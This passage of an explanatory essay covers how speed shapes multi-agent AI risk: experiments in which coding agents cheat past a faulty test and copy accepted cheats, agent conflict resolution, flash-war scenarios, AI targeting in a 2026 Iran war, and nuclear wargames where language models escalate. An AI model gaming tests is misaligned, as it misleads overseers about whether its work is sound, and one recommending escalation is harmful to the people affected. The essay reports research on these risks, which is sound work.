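These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but an accepted cheat has a very large effect. Vaid's tests of single changes to the record help explain why. When he added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so the agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. They also learned a working method from the cheat, which may be why many copied it even after it was rejected.

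Agents could start cheating without an example to follow. In the first round of one experiment, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and no such sentence.

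Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those with none.

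This is unstable in much the same way as the warehouse. A cheater has six neighbours, of whom about a quarter are planted honest agents. If 44 per cent of the ordinary neighbours copy the cheat, one cheater leads to about two more. Cheating would fade if fewer than about 22 per cent copied it, because each cheater would then lead to fewer than one more. This calculation is rough because neighbours can overlap and some agents cheated without seeing anyone else cheat.

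Warnings can reduce cheating. When honest agents in the networks announced that the test was faulty, cheating reached 12 per cent after three rounds instead of 30. In a smaller experiment with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But the warning has to come early, because most agents ignored it once the system had accepted a cheat.

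Agents didn't always keep cheating on later problems. When they moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

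The effect also varied widely between models. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 but from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so other kinds of work might produce different rates.

Vaid didn't vary speed either. Cheating spread from one round to the next, regardless of how long a round took. But an audit that takes a day can reverse the acceptance of a cheat before many people have copied it, while agents that finish a round every few minutes could pass the cheat on hundreds of times by then.

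### Which risks depend on speed?

Hammond and colleagues divide failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list seven factors that can lead to them. They don't rank the factors by how much they depend on speed, but the way each one works suggests a ranking.

| Risk factor | Example | Effect of faster agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent hides what it would accept in a negotiation | Small, unless there is no time to check |
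| Network effects | An error passes from agent to agent | It spreads sooner, but not necessarily further |
| Selection pressures | Training rewards agents for beating others, which favours spite | More rounds of selection per year |
| Destabilising dynamics | Trading programs feed a market crash | Large if agents act faster than their information arrives |
| Commitment and trust | A hacker makes a believable threat to destroy data | Large if the first to commit has an advantage |
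| Emergent agency | Several narrow research programs together can design a dangerous chemical | Small |
| Multi-agent security | Many agents attack a system together | Large if defenders are slower |

Destabilising dynamics have the clearest connection to speed. Hammond and colleagues expect these dynamics to become more common as more fast-moving agents come into use, because competition pushes people to use agents that act much faster than their overseers. They add that a few fast parts can make even a slow system change abruptly, though the models that predict this are simple and may not describe real systems well.

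Several of the researchers' examples would cause trouble at any processing speed. In one experiment, they trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, so the first pulled over to the right for an ambulance and the second to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Two cars with a minute could agree on a side, but in an emergency they might have only a second, so a shared convention would help more than faster thinking.

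In a test called GovSim, language models share a lake, a pasture or a pollution limit. The best of 15 models kept the resource going in only 54 per cent of cases. When one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more, so the problem is mostly incentives. Speed makes this worse if agents can empty the lake before the fish can breed.

Whether a population stays cooperative can also depend on the model its agents use. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 per cent and declined, and cooperation among Gemini agents often fell below 60 per cent. A faster population would go through more generations in a year, so any tendency, good or bad, would develop sooner.

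Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit how many agents interact, how often they update and how large each update is. In the warehouse, this would mean fewer agents, longer rounds or smaller orders, each of which can bring the total correction back under the limit. Another suggestion is to stop agents from all updating at once. If the five agents took turns and had up-to-date figures, each would correct 30 per cent of the remaining shortage, and 17 per cent of the original shortage would be left after all five had acted. But if the figures were still five turns old, the limit would be 28 per cent per turn, so one agent's 30 per cent would be slightly too much.

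### Designing clashes away

Engineers have to deal with these problems wherever several programs control the same equipment. Their work suggests that many apparent conflicts aren't real ones.

*Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that manage a mobile phone network. One is designed to speed up downloads and requests more radio capacity when speeds are too low. The other is designed to save energy and requests less when speeds are higher than necessary. Both adjust the same setting ten times a second. The usual approach treats this as a conflict and lets one agent overrule the other.

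Each agent accepts a range of speeds. If the first accepts 23 to 43 megabits a second and the second accepts 13 to 33, any speed from 23 to 33 suits both. They can share control without a referee because neither acts while the speed stays in that range. If the first accepts only 30 or more and the second only 26 or less, no speed suits both, and someone has to choose.

Agents in a large network can find out whether they are all compatible by comparing their ranges two at a time. If every pair of ranges overlaps, at least one value suits everyone. With ten agents, this takes 45 comparisons for each quantity they all monitor. The method works only for continuous ranges on a single scale. For example, if one person is free on Monday and Tuesday, another on Tuesday and Wednesday, and a third on Monday and Wednesday, any two of them can meet, but no day suits all three.

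In simulations of a single phone mast, two agents' targets were compatible if they differed by no more than 20 megabits a second. When the difference was 17 or less, the agents shared control and missed their acceptable ranges by less than 0.2 per cent on average. Giving one agent priority in those cases would have made the other miss its target unnecessarily. When the difference was just below 20, the average miss rose to about 5.8 per cent, because the equipment had only six settings, none of which produced a speed in the narrow range that suited both. Agents with compatible targets can therefore still miss them if the available settings are too coarse.

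Some agents have opposing goals. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, both running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, control of diesel generators and batteries on a simulated power grid. At an hour when electricity was expensive, one agent's goal was to cut costs by running the generators and draining the batteries, while the other's was to save fuel and charge the batteries in case of a power cut.

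The researchers compared direct negotiation, an AI mediator and a fixed procedure. The fixed procedure repeatedly averages the agents' proposals, giving more weight to an agent that moves towards the previous average. If an agent halves its distance from that average, its weight doubles. This rewards agents for giving way on whatever matters least to them.

Across 20 trials, all three methods produced similar results, using hardly any diesel power and a modest amount of battery power. This was better for both agents than splitting the difference, since the cost-cutting agent gave more weight to the batteries than to the generators. In the trials described in detail, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The fixed procedure ran out of time after ten rounds because the agent whose goal was to charge the batteries became less and less flexible. The system then used the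 latest average, so the power would have stayed on even without an agreement.

Poudel and colleagues tested only one hour on one simulated grid. Several rounds of negotiation between language models would also be too slow for equipment that has to respond within a fraction of a second, so for such equipment the agents would have to agree on rules in advance.

The internet relies on a rule of this kind. A computer sending data gradually speeds up until it detects congestion, then slows down before speeding up again. According to *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, this allowed the internet to grow to tens of millions of connected devices, although each sender has information only about its own congestion and delays. Like Johnson's agents, senders have no information about how many others share a link, but unlike those agents, they follow a rule that limits how strongly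 they react.

A rule that senders must slow down when a network is congested works only if most of them follow it. Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, warned that programs that ignored congestion could take capacity from those that slowed down, and might cause the network to collapse. They proposed that routers, the machines that direct traffic, should identify heavy users that failed to slow down and restrict them. AI agents that share a network, a road or a power grid may need similar enforcement, since an agent that never gives way can benefit when the others do.

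## Could machine-speed reaction turn a crisis into a war?

No outside authority can restrict rival armies the way routers can restrict a sender that refuses to slow down. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears that this could lead to a "flash war". Automated forces on two sides would respond to each other so quickly that the fighting grew before leaders could stop it, much as trading programs drove prices down in the Flash Crash. In an early version of his argument, from CNAS (2018), the think tank where he works, Scharre points out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have. He discussed the idea again in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

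### How a flash war would work

For a flash war to happen, both sides need weapons that can attack without a person approving each strike. Each attack has to provoke another, and the attacks have to grow and come faster than leaders can react. They must also do enough damage that the two governments keep fighting once they have time to decide, instead of calling off the clash.

Suppose one side's system launches 10 drones across a border by mistake, and each side automatically answers every attack with 20 per cent more drones than it faced. The 20th attack will involve about 320 drones, and the two sides will have launched almost 1,900 between them. Reaching that point takes about 20 minutes if each response takes a minute, but almost three weeks if each takes a day, which gives leaders time to step in. If each side instead answers with 20 per cent fewer drones than it faced, the exchange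 dies out after about 50 drones in total, however fast the machines are. As with the warehouse agents, the trouble grows only if the responses are too strong.

War also differs from trading in ways that could slow the exchange. Programs can trade the same futures contract back and forth all day, but an attack drone can usually be used only once. If each side in the example has 1,000 drones near the border, one will run out during the 20th attack, and bringing more could take days. Moving troops and ships also takes time, and leaders still decide whether to start a full-scale war. A fast exchange might therefore end as a bloody border incident rather than a war. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous use of AI to be in cyberattacks, partly because they have fewer physical limits.

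Since at least the 1980s, warships have had defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically once the crew switches them on. Armed forces have rarely used these automatic modes in combat, and Scharre thinks it will take decades for machine-speed fighting to spread along a whole front.

Weapons that find their own targets are already in use, however. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by Russian drones that their operators could no longer control. The drones' software was looking for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. The attack shows the danger of letting machines attack unsupervised, but a flash war would also require the other side's machines to hit back.

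### Why armies might cut human review

Senior American officers generally say they want people to stay in control of attacks. Scharre worries that competition will push them to hand that control to machines. He quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

Suppose two rival countries each have a person check every automated response. If only one country drops the check, it gains a military advantage worth 8 and its rival loses 8. Each country that drops the check also makes an accidental clash more likely, which loses each country an average of 3. The table shows one country's results.

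| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the check | 0 | −11 |
| Drop the check | 5 | −6 |

Both countries drop the check and end up with −6 instead of 0, like the two firms that each bought a faster system. The pressure to drop it disappears if the added risk of accidents outweighs the 8 a country could gain from speed. Countries might therefore keep people in charge of nuclear weapons but not of defences against drones.

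Rivals can sometimes escape such a trap by threatening to retaliate, but only if they can see what the other side does. A government can count another country's missiles but can't easily tell whether a person or a program approved a strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nobody can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. An agreement to limit such systems would be hard to enforce.

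Human review can also shrink without anyone abolishing it. Sandberg notes that as drones get faster, the pilot becomes the slowest part of the system. A morally responsible decision takes time, yet the pilot gets blamed both for being slow and for choosing badly.

But an army that makes fewer mistakes might beat a faster one. Scharre thinks that in most military revolutions, working out how to use a new technology mattered more than getting it first.

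### AI in the Iran war

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is some of the best evidence of how AI changes the pace of fighting. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted messages to locate enemy positions. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before they had it.

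According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. CSET also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who said that people would always make the final decision to shoot but that AI could reduce hours or days of work to seconds.

Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That works out to about 325 a day after the first day, so the opening pace didn't last. Planners may have chosen many of the first targets before the war, and aircraft still had to fly to them. The figures come from the American government. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* attributes the same totals to the military's Central Command.

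It is harder to tell how carefully people checked the targets. The number of reviewers isn't public, but a team of 20 working eight hours each on the first day would have had less than ten minutes of one person's time for each of 1,000 targets. The White House said all the targets were legitimate, but news organisations reported the destruction of civilian buildings, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that misunderstandings about AI's role in the strikes have distracted from how much deliberation armies are giving up for speed.

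The campaign shows that AI can speed up a war that leaders have already started, but it isn't evidence that AI makes wars start more often.

### A wargame with autonomous weapons

Since no flash war has happened, researchers have used simulations to study how one might. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the research institute RAND ran a wargame set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power. People played the governments, and every side had autonomous weapons. Players could change how autonomously their machines operated, and did so to signal their resolve.

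The machines' speed led to escalation the players hadn't intended. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting in the game killed people, and the first deaths made the crisis much more tense.

The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. But this was one exploratory game, so it can't show how often such escalation would happen or whether the same players would have avoided it with slower machines.

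### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Other researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, truthfully or not, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

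At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the study, but a model chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, focuses on this rule. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental, so its rival could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack.

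Some scenarios had a deadline, which made a large difference.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 9 | 12 |
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| Games GPT-5.2 won | 0% | 75% |
| Games Claude won | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2's typical peak on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war | 175 | 900 |

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when a game had no deadline, but escalated sharply when it was about to lose and had few turns left. Testing a model in a slow crisis might therefore be of little use for predicting what it would do in a hurried one. But the deadline limited the number of turns, not how long a model could think. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, such as fear of a first strike, so the stakes may explain part of the change.

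The rules also rewarded escalation, because whichever side took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A real government that gained a province this way could still lose its largest cities.

A different test found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varying details such as which country the model was advising. The models chose from a fixed list of actions and answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent.

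Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne's figure is per game and Jensen's is per decision. If two players each make 16 decisions in a game, about the average in Payne's study, and each decision carries a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one player will use nuclear weapons in about 48 per cent of games. That is half of Payne's figure. His rules probably explain some of the rest, and an opponent who fights back might too. Faster systems could raise the risk in each crisis by fitting more decisions into it.

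The models' answers were often inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An adviser who asked a model only once might not notice the inconsistency. But because models are fast, staff could ask the same question 100 times and treat a wide spread of answers as a warning.

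These simulations are better evidence about AI advisers than about governments. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that wargames are useful because they reveal how people make decisions, which a game between models can't do. They suspect that models escalate because they are trained on books about threats and resolve, and on official statements that exaggerate countries' willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to test theories of war, likewise doesn't claim that models behave like states.

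Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The results matter more for the advice those people receive. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than human experts.

### Minutes to decide

Real nuclear crises can have deadlines too. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time for the two leaders to talk by phone, and about five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi.

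Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. Suppose it takes a minute to detect a launch, two minutes to check the warning and another minute to reach the leader. If AI cuts the check to ten seconds, the leader gains 110 seconds.

| Time left for the leader to decide | Moscow–Washington | Islamabad–Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 26 minutes | 1 minute |
| With AI | 27 minutes 50 seconds | 2 minutes 50 seconds |

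The same improvement hardly matters in the first case but almost triples the time in the second. The extra time helps only if the government gives it to its leader instead of using the faster system to launch sooner.

Leaders also don't need to decide before a missile lands if they could still retaliate afterwards. A country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can wait to see whether a warning is real. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war depends fundamentally on this ability to retaliate. AI that could find submarines might therefore be more dangerous than AI that speeds up warnings.

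Waiting has mattered before. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more. He correctly concluded that it was a false alarm and didn't report it to his superiors as an attack.

A fast computer could help by checking one warning against others. If satellites give one false alarm a year, and a separate radar system would wrongly confirm one in 1,000 of them, a false alarm would be confirmed once in 1,000 years on average. This estimate holds only if the two systems make mistakes independently.

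AI might also make confident mistakes. Scharre points out that nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like, so engineers can't properly train or test a system to recognise one. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a program called VRYAN to predict an American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB agents had an incentive to send in reports even when they meant nothing, so the program relied on bad data, and a faster computer would have produced the same errors sooner.

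Two warning systems could even trigger alarms in each other. In an example from United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, an AI estimates a 70 per cent chance of attack, so its country prepares its defences. The rival's AI interprets these preparations as a sign of an attack, and the rival prepares too, which seems to confirm the first prediction. The article recommends "deliberate friction", such as extra human checks before a system can act. Such checks are easier to fit into 30 minutes' warning than into five.

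AI could also help rivals communicate. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say the superpowers contained Cold War crises partly because they had direct contact and hours to decide. They warn that AI could shorten that time, but think it could also provide better tools for managing a crisis.

Better information might prevent some wars before they reach that point. Scharre thinks AI could make surprise attacks harder by helping countries spot troops gathering, though it could also make military strength harder to judge, because it's easier to count planes than to assess the quality of an algorithm. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies saw the preparations and shared what they knew with European allies. This helped persuade the allies that an attack was coming, but it didn't prevent the invasion.
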